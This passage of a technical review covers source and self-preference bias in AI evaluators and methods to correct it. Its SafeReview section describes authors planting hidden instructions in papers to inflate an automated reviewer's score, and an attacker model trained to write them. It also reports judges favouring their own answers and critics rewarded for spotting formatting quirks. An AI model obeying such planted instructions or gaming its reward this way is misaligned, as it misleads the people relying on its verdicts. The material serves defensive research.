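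This parallel makes predictability a plausible cause, but the direct evidence is weak. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and the retrievers' scores, so perplexity accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl tested whether retrievers give a higher score to the version of a passage that they can predict better. They did so about half the time or less, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on SciFact before supervision. But to get predictions from a retriever, the researchers attached an output layer from another model, BERT, and that layer may not work well with an encoder whose weights have changed in training.

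The broader explanation, that retrievers learn some surface difference between relevant and other passages, has better support. Huang and colleagues calculated the average change in embedding from a non-relevant passage to a relevant one, and the average change from a human passage to its machine version. The directions of these two changes are much more similar than random directions would be.

They also tested the explanation by changing the training data. In one version, the non-relevant passages for each query were ones that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries. Both kinds of passage then came from the same pool, so they were hard to tell apart by surface features. In another version, the non-relevant passages came from the wider collection and were hard to tell apart from relevant ones by topic.

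The researchers measured the preference as human text's share of the top five results minus machine text's share, with higher ranks counting for more. If machine passages rank first, third and fifth and human passages rank second and fourth, the score is −0.28. The retriever trained on the single pool averaged −0.023, and the one trained on the wider collection averaged −0.109. Drawing both kinds of passage from one pool removed most of the bias but also made the retriever less accurate. The two versions differed in difficulty as well as in surface features, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

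### Correcting the ranking without retraining

Developers can also reduce the bias in a retriever that they have already trained. Huang and colleagues take the average change in embedding from a human passage to its machine version and scale it to a length of 1, which gives a direction $n$. They then remove the part of each passage's embedding $v$ that lies along this direction:

$$v' = v - \langle v, n \rangle\, n.$$

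The term $\langle v, n \rangle$ measures how far the embedding extends in the machine direction. If it is 0.5 for a machine passage and 0.2 for the human original, the subtraction makes it 0 for both, and that difference can no longer affect their ranking. This resembles the experiment in which researchers subtracted a label's direction from a judge's hidden state to bring the judge's score back to normal. The same subtraction applies to every passage, so it doesn't require knowing who wrote any of them.

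The researchers estimated the direction from 1,100 pairs of human and machine passages, taken from collections other than the one they were testing. Across five collections, the correction left 10% of the original bias in the retriever ANCE, 48% in RetroMAE, 52% in coCondenser, 65% in TAS-B and 67% in DRAGON. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests on passages from a newer model, Qwen3-32B, so it isn't limited to text from one model.

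The remaining bias probably comes from differences that don't lie along a single direction. Removing more directions might reduce it further, but could also discard useful information. The machine direction overlaps with the direction that separates relevant passages from the rest, so even this correction may remove some of the retriever's information about relevance.

### Newer evaluators

Much of this evidence comes from old models. Roytburg and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4 generations, and most of the retrieval results use passages written by Llama 2. The reviewers in *LLM-REVal* and the judges that Yang and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. The most recent evaluator in these studies is Claude Opus 4.7, one of the AI meta-reviewers. None of the studies tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

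Better models are not necessarily fairer, either. Roytburg and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models often kept more of their self-preference after the correction than smaller ones did. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a model answers questions and how much it favours its own answers. Self-preference was only 0.024 in DeepSeek's March 2025 V3 model but 0.226 in its successor, V3.2, so developers need to test each new version of an evaluator.

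## Training evaluators to ignore the source

Deleting a byline leaves the author's style in place, so an evaluator may still treat human and machine work differently. Developers can change either the text before the evaluator reads it or the evaluator itself. Changing the text is simpler because it needs no training and works even with models whose weights the developer can't access.

### Disguising the author

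Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on models judging their own answers. Each model read passages of about 4,200 words, answered multiple-choice questions about them and gave a short reason for each answer. It then judged its own answer against another model's, in both orders. Mahbub and Feng dropped inconsistent verdicts and focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In a separate test, the judges tried to identify which answer was theirs. They tended to prefer the wrong answers that they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

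The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges more likely to choose the rival's correct answer. GPT-OSS 20B did so 31.4% of the time, up from 28.3%, and Mistral Small did so 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. The edits don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers with their edited versions and found no difference in quality, and the edits affected judges much less when another model had written the answer.

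Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms made it harder for judges to recognise their own answers, but this doesn't fit Mistral Small. Before the edits, it picked out its own answer only 8.3% of the time, well below chance, yet its accuracy rose more than that of the three other judges in the same table.

The edits can also make a judge less accurate when its own answer is correct. Across all pairs with one correct answer, six of nine judges became more accurate and three less accurate. The largest drop, 2.8 points, was for DeepSeek-V3, which has a strong self-preference.

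A similar method worked on code. Another model rewrote two judges' faulty programs in a different style, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that produced the same outputs as the originals. Each judge compared its own programs with correct ones by six other models. Rewriting raised accuracy in eight of these twelve match-ups and left it unchanged in four.

A complete disguise can strengthen self-preference even if a small one reduces it. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference became stronger than it had been with no disguise. They suggest that once the answers no longer differed in style, judges chose the one they agreed with, which in these cases was the wrong one.

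That would be a judgment error rather than source bias, since a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one should prefer it no matter who wrote it. But such an error doesn't explain why self-preference rose above its original level. The judges may have weakened the rival's reasoning when they paraphrased it. The human quality check covered only the synonym edits, so it can't rule this out.

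A journal would have trouble using any of these methods. The synonym and code edits changed only the judge's own answer, and the paraphrasing changed only the rival's, so each requires knowing who wrote which answer. Mahbub and Feng didn't test editing both answers. They also compared only model-written answers. Even a synonym can change the meaning of a proof or a contract.

### An adversary that looks for the source

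The alternative is to train the evaluator until authorship no longer affects its verdicts. The evidence for the main training methods comes from studies of other attributes, such as a writer's race, an essay's topic or an answer's length, so applying it to human and machine authorship is an extrapolation.

The oldest of these methods adds a second model, an adversary, which tries to work out the source from the evaluator's internal state. Let $h(x)$ be the encoding of text $x$, the list of numbers that the evaluator computes as it reads. A scorer $c$ turns the encoding into a score, and the adversary $a$ uses the same encoding to predict the source $s$. If $y$ is the work's true quality, training pursues two goals at once:

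$$\min_{a}\; L_{\text{source}}\big(a(h(x)),\, s\big)$$

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L_{\text{score}}\big(c(h(x)),\, y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{source}}\big(a(h(x)),\, s\big)$$

The adversary learns to predict the source, while the encoder and scorer learn to predict quality. The minus sign means the encoder is also rewarded when the adversary fails. The developer chooses $\lambda$ based on how much scoring accuracy they will give up to hide the source.

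Suppose an encoding that reveals the source has a scoring loss of 0.40, and the adversary gives the correct source a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11. An encoding that hides the source has a scoring loss of 0.45, and the adversary gives each source a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If $\lambda$ is 1, the totals are 0.29 and −0.24, so training favours the encoding that hides the source. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the totals are about 0.39 and 0.42, so training favours the one that reveals it.

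Developers usually train all three parts together with a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier trained on labelled examples from one domain to work in another, so their adversary was trained to predict which domain an example came from. A longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), develops the same method.

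The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own. When the evaluator reads a text, the layer passes the encoding to the adversary unchanged. The scorer predicts the quality, the adversary predicts the source, and the training program computes both losses. The program then works backwards to find each loss's gradient, which shows how a small change in each number would raise or lower that loss. It updates the adversary's weights as usual, to improve the adversary's next guess. The layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ before passing it to the encoder, which therefore changes in the direction that makes the guess worse.

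For example, one number in the encoding might rise when the prose is full of chatbot vocabulary. If its gradient is −0.2 for the scoring loss and −0.5 for the source loss, raising it would help both the scorer and the adversary. Ordinary training would add the gradients to get −0.7 and raise the number. With $\lambda = 1$, the layer turns −0.5 into +0.5, so the total is +0.3 and training lowers the number. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the layer turns −0.5 into +0.1, so the total is −0.1 and training still raises the number, but more slowly.

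### What the adversary gets to see

The adversary's input determines which kind of equality the training promotes. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) gives the adversary the evaluator's prediction instead of the full encoding. If the adversary can't tell human from machine work by the scores alone, both sources must have the same distribution of scores, and so the same average. This is equal acceptance, and training for it penalises even a perfect evaluator when the sources differ in quality.

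In the journal with 200 human and 200 machine manuscripts, a perfect evaluator accepts the 120 sound human works and the 60 sound machine works. An adversary that sees only the verdicts can guess "human" for every accepted work and "machine" for every rejected one. It will be right about 120 human and 140 machine manuscripts, or 65% of the total. Training the evaluator against this adversary would push it to accept unsound machine work or reject sound human work.

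The remedy in the same paper is to give the adversary the true quality as well as the prediction:

$$a(\hat{y}) \;\rightarrow\; \text{equal acceptance}, \qquad a(\hat{y},\, y) \;\rightarrow\; \text{equal error rates},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the evaluator's score. An adversary that knows which manuscripts are sound can still guess the source with 65% accuracy, but the perfect evaluator's verdicts no longer add anything to its guess. The encoder can't change which works are sound, so it has no reason to change its verdicts. The test of success is therefore whether the verdict improves the adversary's guess, and the adversary's accuracy doesn't have to fall to 50%.

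*Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018) built both versions for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A survey, *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021), describes a third, in which the adversary trains only on cases with a good outcome, which for a journal would be the sound works. This version does not address errors on unsound work, so the evaluator could still be too lenient toward one source.

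Another approach is to balance the training data. The journal could train on 60 sound and 80 unsound manuscripts from each source, so that soundness doesn't predict authorship. Hiding an attribute in balanced data guarantees equal acceptance rates but not equal error rates, although Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, say it guarantees both. For example, an evaluator might accept 90% of sound and 10% of unsound human works, but 70% of sound and 30% of unsound machine works. If half the works from each source are sound, it accepts 50% from each, so its verdicts don't help an adversary predict the source. They would help an adversary that also had the soundness labels, because machines wrote three quarters of the unsound works the evaluator accepts.

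Giving the adversary each text's true quality is therefore safer, but it requires quality ratings for the training texts. If those ratings come from a panel that dislikes chatbot prose, the evaluator can learn the panel's prejudice without the adversary detecting it.

### Recovering what the adversary missed

An encoding may still contain information about the source even if an adversary fails to find it. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training small models to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. They inferred race from dialect and location. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

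By the end of training, the adversary did no better than guessing. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call an attacker, to predict the same attribute from the encodings. The table shows how often the attacker was right, alongside figures from models trained without an adversary.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
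|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

In the sentiment and race test, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time and the attacker 56.0%, although the two had the same design and trained on the same tweets. On new tweets, the attacker was right 59.7% of the time. In the gender and age tests, adversarial training removed very little of the information about those traits and lowered accuracy on the main task by about two points.

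A likely reason is that the encoder learns to defeat only one adversary, whose weights keep changing during training. It can do that without erasing the information, by encoding it in a form that the adversary can't currently detect. A new classifier can then learn to detect the information because the encoding no longer changes.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and higher values of $\lambda$. These reduced the leak somewhat, but none eliminated it, and above $\lambda = 5$ the model stopped learning its main task. They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove an attribute from text. *How to keep text private?* (2022), a review of methods for protecting personal information, also describes the leak as reduced but not eliminated.

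Unbalanced training data made the leak worse. When one racial group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones, an attacker could identify race from the sentiment model's encodings 73.5% of the time, up from 64.5%. An evaluator could have the same problem if most of the good work in its training data is human-written.

These were small models from 2018, and a large language model's encoding has far more room to store the source. But an evaluator can store the source without using it. If an attacker can recover the source from the encoding, the scorer could use it too, and only the verdicts can show whether it does. The verdicts therefore matter more for equal strictness, although the stored information remains a risk if someone later retrains the scorer on new data.

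### An essay scorer trained to ignore the topic

*Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient reversal to train a working evaluator of school essays to ignore an essay's topic. Schools often have marked essays on old topics but none on a new one, so the evaluator should learn what makes an essay good on any topic.

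The system uses BERT, an older language model, and leaves its weights fixed. Training instead adjusts soft prompts, which are short lists of numbers that the system places before the essay. All topics share one soft prompt, and each topic also has its own.

Training alternates between the shared prompt and the topic prompts. While the topic prompts stay fixed, the system sorts each essay into one of four grades and predicts separate marks for traits such as organisation and word choice. Adversaries predict from the encoding whether the essay comes from an old topic or the new one, and a gradient reversal layer reverses their gradients to train the shared prompt to make that prediction harder. The shared prompt then stays fixed while the topic prompts learn from the grades and marks, with no adversary. Essays on the new topic have no grades, so the system assigns them provisional ones based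 on the most similar essays.

Zhang and colleagues used 12,987 essays on eight topics and treated each in turn as the new topic. They measured agreement with human markers on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement averaged 0.594 with the adversaries and 0.575 without them.

| Trait | Without adversaries | With adversaries |
|---|---|---|
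| Overall mark | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| Organisation | 0.485 | 0.531 |
| Word choice | 0.562 | 0.610 |
| Keeping to the topic | 0.625 | 0.618 |
| Language | 0.591 | 0.583 |
| Narrative quality | 0.647 | 0.644 |

The adversaries helped most with traits that have little to do with the topic. They slightly hurt the scoring of how well an essay keeps to its topic, which an evaluator can't judge without knowing the topic. The separate topic prompts are meant to supply that knowledge, but they didn't fully make up for the loss. Something similar could happen with authorship. Hiding the source should do little harm when the evaluator checks a proof, but in a school essay the cues that reveal a machine may overlap with the prose style that a teacher is marking.

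Alignment can also reduce accuracy when the groups really differ. Without the adversaries, agreement was slightly higher on three of the eight topics. Zhang and colleagues note that these three were written for tenth-grade students and suggest that forcing such essays to look like the others lowered agreement.

The experiment measured agreement with markers, so it doesn't show whether the system became equally strict across topics. Zhang and colleagues offer plots in which essays on different topics overlap as evidence that the encodings contained less information about the topic. The tweet experiments are a reason to run a stronger test, such as training a new classifier to predict the topic from the encodings.

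### Training on matched examples

Another way to make an evaluator ignore a feature is to show it examples where the feature is misleading. Zhou and colleagues did this for 12 features, including length, confident wording, attractive formatting and a stated gender or race, but not for whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

The researchers began with questions that each had a better and a worse answer. For each feature of the text, GPT-4o wrote additional bad answers that contained subtle errors but strongly displayed the feature, for instance by citing an impressive authority for a false claim. GPT-4o then checked whether the better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the pairs that failed.

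Judges that write out their reasons first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per feature. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, in which they wrote several judgments of the same pair, earning 1 point for each correct verdict and losing half a point for each badly formatted one.

A model that outputs only a score has no reasoning to reward, so Zhou and colleagues used a contrastive loss of the same kind that trains document retrievers:

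$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(y^+)/\tau}}{e^{r(y^+)/\tau} + e^{r(y^-)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{r(\tilde{y}_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ is the ordinary worse answer, and each $\tilde{y}_i$ is a bad answer with the misleading feature. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the better answer scores 2, the worse one 1, and a confidently worded wrong answer 3. The loss is 1.41, but it would be 0.31 without the confident answer. The evaluator can reduce the loss most quickly by no longer giving credit for confidence.

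The table compares this training with ordinary training on the same models. Bias sensitivity is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the researchers add a misleading feature.

| Evaluator | Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, writes reasons | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, writes reasons | Bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
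| Qwen2.5 7B, score only | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, score only | Bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, score only | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, score only | Bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Bias sensitivity fell by nearly half in the judge that writes reasons and by about two-thirds in the two evaluators that output only a score. Accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1 to 3 points. All three evaluators did 2.6 to 4.0 points worse on JudgeBench, a general test of judging, but the two that output only a score improved on RM-Bench, another general test.

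The last column shows that after bias-aware training, all three evaluators were more accurate with the misleading feature than without it. This may be a problem, because an evaluator that ignored the feature should do about equally well in both cases. In most of these tests the feature belongs to the worse answer, as it does in the training data, so the evaluators may have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. Bias sensitivity can't detect this, because it counts only verdicts that go from right to wrong. The rewriting may instead have made some bad answers easier to spot.

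The same design would be dangerous if applied to authorship. Suppose a reward model scores a sound work 1 point above a flawed one and adds a bonus $b$ to machine-written work. If a machine wrote the flawed work in every training pair, the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 0.31 when $b$ is 0 to 0.13 when $b$ is −1. Training would therefore teach the evaluator to mark down machine-written work.

If half the pairs set a sound human work against a flawed machine work, and the other half do the reverse, the average loss is

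$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[-\log\sigma(1-b) - \log\sigma(1+b)\Big].$$

This is smallest, at 0.31, when $b = 0$, and a bonus or penalty of 1 point raises it to 0.41. A developer would therefore need a sound and a flawed version of each work in both human and machine prose, with flaws of the same kind and severity for both sources.

### FairJudge's three stages

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing authorship. It trained judges to ignore the order, length and formatting of answers, as well as which model an answer came from ("teacher model provenance").

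Their training has three stages. The judge first imitates worked examples that state the marking criteria, explain the reasoning and give a verdict. In the second stage, it sees pairs of judgments on the same answers, one that follows the criteria and one that an irrelevant cue has swayed, and learns to prefer the first. This stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model:

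$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(v^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(v^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(v^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(v^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $v^+$ is the preferred judgment of input $x$ and $v^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the judge gives to a judgment, and $\pi_0$ is the probability a fixed copy of the judge gives to it. The loss falls as the judge favors $v^+$ over $v^-$ more strongly, relative to the copy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly changes from the copy's probabilities count. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with changes in probability in place of scores.

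The third stage uses reinforcement learning to make the judge's scores for single answers agree with its choices between two answers. For example, a judge is inconsistent if it gives one answer 8 and another 6, then calls them a tie. The reward compares each verdict with reference scores, not with the judge's other verdicts, so the verdicts should become more consistent as they move closer to the reference.

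The full training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human annotators from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, which targets bias, agreement was 75.7%. Single scores and paired choices agreed 65.5% of the time after training, up from 60.6%, so they still conflicted in about a third of cases.

None of these figures measures how often a misleading cue changed a verdict before and after training. The results therefore support the claim that FairJudge is more accurate and somewhat more consistent, but they don't establish that it treats answers from different models equally. Yang, Feng and colleagues take the preferred judgments in the second stage from a stronger model. If that model favours machine prose, FairJudge will learn the same preference.

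### A reviewer and an attacker trained together

Matched examples cover only the misleading features that developers think of. A second model can search for others if its reward is the size of the evaluator's error. This model is also an adversary, but it writes texts for the evaluator to misjudge instead of reading the evaluator's encoding.

*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used such an adversary to defend against hidden instructions, which some authors might plant in a paper to make an automated reviewer raise its score. The reviewer is DeepReviewer, a 14-billion-parameter model, and the attacker is the smaller Qwen3 4B.

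In each round, the reviewer first scores a clean paper. The attacker then writes eight different insertions for that paper, and the reviewer scores the paper again with each one. The attacker's reward is the rise in score.

In the second phase, the improved attacker writes new insertions for the training papers, and the reviewer learns from them by direct preference optimisation. For each altered paper, the preferred output is the review that the reviewer wrote for the clean version, and the rejected output is the one it wrote for the altered version. This trains the reviewer to give its clean-paper verdict even when the insertion is present. The next round starts with an attacker trained against this stronger reviewer.

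Xin and colleagues trained on 500 papers from one conference and tested on 1,286 from another. They treated the second conference's decisions as correct, so a false acceptance is a paper that the evaluator accepted but the conference had rejected.

| Attacker | False acceptance, original reviewer | False acceptance, SafeReview | False rejection, original reviewer | False rejection, SafeReview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
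| None | 30.1% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 38.2% | 25.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.4% | 45.3% | 14.7% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.6% | 37.0% | 29.5% | 34.4% |

SafeReview made the attacks less effective but didn't stop them. Against the strongest attacker, it accepted 45.3% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 29.5% when nobody tampered with them. Repeating the training rounds helped only a little. A reviewer trained for one round had false acceptance rates 1.3 to 3.6 points higher than SafeReview's. The training didn't harm reviews of clean papers, and false rejections of those papers fell by 9 points.

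A developer could adapt this loop to authorship by replacing the attacker with a model that rewrites a paper's prose to change its score without changing its argument. Rewriting is harder to control than inserting an instruction because it might alter the research itself, so someone would have to check that the original and the rewrite were equally sound.

The larger difficulty is choosing which verdict the reviewer should keep. Xin and colleagues say that their training aims for consistency, not better reviews, which makes sense when the clean paper's verdict is the obvious reference. With a human and a machine version of the same paper, neither verdict is an obvious reference. If the reviewer accepts an unsound paper in machine prose and rejects it in human prose, training it to keep the machine version's verdict would make it wrongly accept both.

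## Training evaluators to reject a writer's output

To train an evaluator to ignore whether a human or a model wrote a text, developers need examples that someone has checked for soundness. A rejection objective does not require this checking. It rewards the evaluator for rejecting a writer model's outputs, or for ranking them below human texts. Developers only need to label which texts the model wrote, which they already know.

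Human texts for comparison are easy to find, for example among highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025, *Escaping the Verifier*). Labelled machine errors are much scarcer, because someone has to find each error first, and human reviewers overlook most of the errors that researchers plant in manuscripts.

A fixed evaluator also becomes less useful as the writer improves. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a frozen judge can only teach a writer the judge's existing preferences, so progress stops once the writer satisfies them. The writer may also begin to produce texts unlike any in the evaluator's training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models often give high scores to poor texts of this kind. A rejection objective can supply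 new examples each time the writer changes.

The risk is that some of the writer's outputs are good, and the objective rewards the evaluator for rejecting those too.

### What an ideal discriminator learns

The simplest rejection objective trains a discriminator, a classifier that tells model outputs from human reference texts. It gives each text $x$ a score $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that a person wrote the text. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, training maximises

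$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{human}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{machine}}}\big[\log (1 - D(x))\big],$$

where $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ is how often text $x$ occurs among the human references and $p_{\text{machine}}(x)$ is how often the model writes it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, derive the best possible score by looking at one text at a time. Text $x$ contributes

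$$p_{\text{human}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{machine}}(x)\log(1-D(x)).$$

This is largest where its derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is zero:

$$\frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{D(x)} - \frac{p_{\text{machine}}(x)}{1-D(x)} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x)+p_{\text{machine}}(x)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the score is the probability that a person wrote the text. A text's soundness affects the score only if human and machine texts differ in how often they are sound.

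Suppose every human reference is sound, 90% are plainly written, and 10% have the polish typical of chatbots. Half of the machine texts are sound and 20% are plain, and the plain ones are as likely to be sound as the polished ones. The table shows how an ideal discriminator would score each kind of text.

| Text | Share of human references | Share of machine texts | Score | Score if trained on sound machine texts only |
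|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and plain | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Sound and polished | 10% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Unsound and plain | 0% | 10% | 0 | No examples |
| Unsound and polished | 0% | 40% | 0 | No examples |

A sound plain text scores $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$, and an equally sound polished one scores $0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.2$. A journal that accepted everything scoring at least 0.5 would accept no unsound work, but it would reject 10% of the sound human texts and 80% of the sound machine texts.

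A developer might try to fix this by removing the unsound machine texts from the training data, so that the discriminator doesn't learn to associate machine prose with errors. Of the remaining machine texts, 20% are plain and 80% are polished. A plain text now scores $0.9/(0.9+0.2) = 0.82$ and a polished one $0.1/(0.1+0.8) = 0.11$, so the gap between two equally sound texts is as wide as before. Style is now the only difference between the sources, so training no longer rewards the discriminator for detecting errors.

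A discriminator that couldn't detect errors would give the same two scores even if the unsound texts stayed in, 0.82 for every plain text and 0.11 for every polished one, sound or not. Style is also the better clue to the source in this example. A classifier that uses only style is right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for one that uses only soundness. Style is probably easier to detect, too, so a real discriminator is likely to learn it first.

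The preference for plain prose would disappear if the writer changed its style. Suppose it learned to write plainly 90% of the time but still made errors in half of its texts. Sound texts would score 0.67 in either style and unsound ones 0, so the evaluator could separate the sources only by finding flaws. A training set with the same mix of styles from both sources would have the same effect. Developers therefore have a reason to train the writer and the evaluator together, although once the styles match, an evaluator that can't find the flaws would give every text 0.5.

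### A critic that picks out the expert's answer

Cai and colleagues train one language model jointly as a writer and a critic, on tasks where they assume no program can check the answer. As the writer, the model reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it is given that answer and an expert's, reasons about both, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. They call this a relativistic critic because it compares two answers instead of judging one alone.

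The critic earns 1 point for choosing the expert's answer and nothing for choosing the writer's. The writer earns 1 point when the critic chooses its answer. In the maths experiments, a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the writer 0.6. A critic that guesses between two indistinguishable answers averages 0.5, so it does better to declare a tie. Choosing an answer earns it more on average only when it is more than 55% sure which one is the expert's.

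In each round, the writer gives several answers to each question, and the critic compares each one with the expert's. The critic then trains on comparisons, half from the current round and half from a replay buffer of the writer's earlier answers. The writer and critic share one model, which reinforcement learning updates on both tasks at once. Without the buffer, the writer cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and the critic eventually declared a tie every time. The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, was 41.3% with the full method and 35.4% without the buffer.

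Training treats every answer from the writer as one to reject, even when it is correct. On maths problems, the critic is instructed to say which answer is correct, but it is rewarded for identifying the expert's. If both answers are correct, the critic earns 0.55 for honestly declaring a tie and 1 for recognising the expert's answer by a quirk of formatting. Both answers are correct more often as the writer improves. In Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 made from four given numbers, the trained writer was right more than half the time.

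Cai and colleagues ran a tournament after training that helps show what the critic had learned. The writer gave several answers to each question, and the critic compared them two at a time until one remained. All the answers came from the same writer, so recognising that writer couldn't help the critic choose. The table compares the results with those from ordinary imitation of the expert answers and from training with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

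| Task | Imitation | Critic training | Critic training, then tournament | Verifier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy (1.5B parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy (7B) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem (7B) | 5.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% | No verifier |

On the maths tasks, the tournament raised accuracy by 11 to 21 points, so the critic could often tell a right answer from a wrong one. Some of this ability may not come from the training, since an untrained model with 3 billion parameters also gained 10 points on DeepMath under the same tournament settings, and one with 7 billion gained 7. On poetry, the tournament did not change the win rate.

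One explanation is that the critic had little style to learn from in the maths answers, because it was given only final answers, such as "π", without the reasoning. Poems show more of the writer's style, and a critic that learned to recognise that style would be no use for choosing among the writer's own poems. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score for its poems rose slightly after the tournament, from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. GPT-5 judged all the poems, so its preferences may also have affected the results.

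Poetry is the only one of the three tasks that clearly compares human and machine writing. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers for Countdown, and the DeepMath references are the dataset's own answers. The best evidence that the critic learned to judge quality comes from these two tasks, but they reveal the least about how it would treat human and machine prose.

### Checking correctness separately

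Damani and colleagues use a discriminator for a different purpose. They want a writer whose work is correct and also resembles human work, so their discriminator is supposed to detect the source. A verifier checks correctness, and the writer's reward for output $y$ is

$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the verifier}] \times D(\phi(y)),$$

where $\phi$ selects the features that the discriminator may see. A correct bug fix that the discriminator rates 30% likely to be human earns 0.3, and an incorrect one earns nothing, however human it looks. A common alternative to $D$ in such methods is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, but it would give the correct fix −0.85, so the writer would do better to get the answer wrong.

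The discriminator trains on its own for 20 steps before the writer starts to learn. Each training batch is half human references and half model outputs that passed the verifier. Half of those model outputs come from a buffer of the latest ones, and half from a random sample of all the passing outputs so far, so that the discriminator can still recognize patterns from the writer's earlier outputs. It updates only when its accuracy on the newest outputs falls below 80%, because a discriminator that always tells human and model text apart gives the writer little to learn from.

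The rejected class therefore contains only outputs that passed the verifier. If the verifier is reliable, the label carries no information about correctness, as in the plain and polished example once the unsound texts are removed. The discriminator can still learn qualities that users care about but the verifier doesn't check, such as whether a fix changes one line or rewrites the whole program.

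Damani and colleagues tested the method on 22,000 buggy programs from coding competitions, each paired with a human programmer's fix. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as after training with the verifier alone. The writer trained only with the verifier tended to rewrite programs from scratch, while the writer trained with both signals made small changes like those in the human fixes.

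Damani and colleagues also trained a writer on the discriminator's score alone, without removing incorrect fixes from the rejected class. This discriminator could have used errors to identify machine fixes, which would have taught the writer to avoid errors. The writer learned to make small edits, but its fixes were no more accurate. They conclude that an edit's style is easier to learn from examples than its correctness. A discriminator can therefore fail to learn quality even when quality would help it identify the source.

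In their story-writing experiment, the discriminator took another shortcut by relying heavily on length when it read the full stories. The length of the writer's stories swung up and down as the writer tried to adapt. The researchers fixed this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and showing the discriminator only the summaries. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the trained writer's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%.

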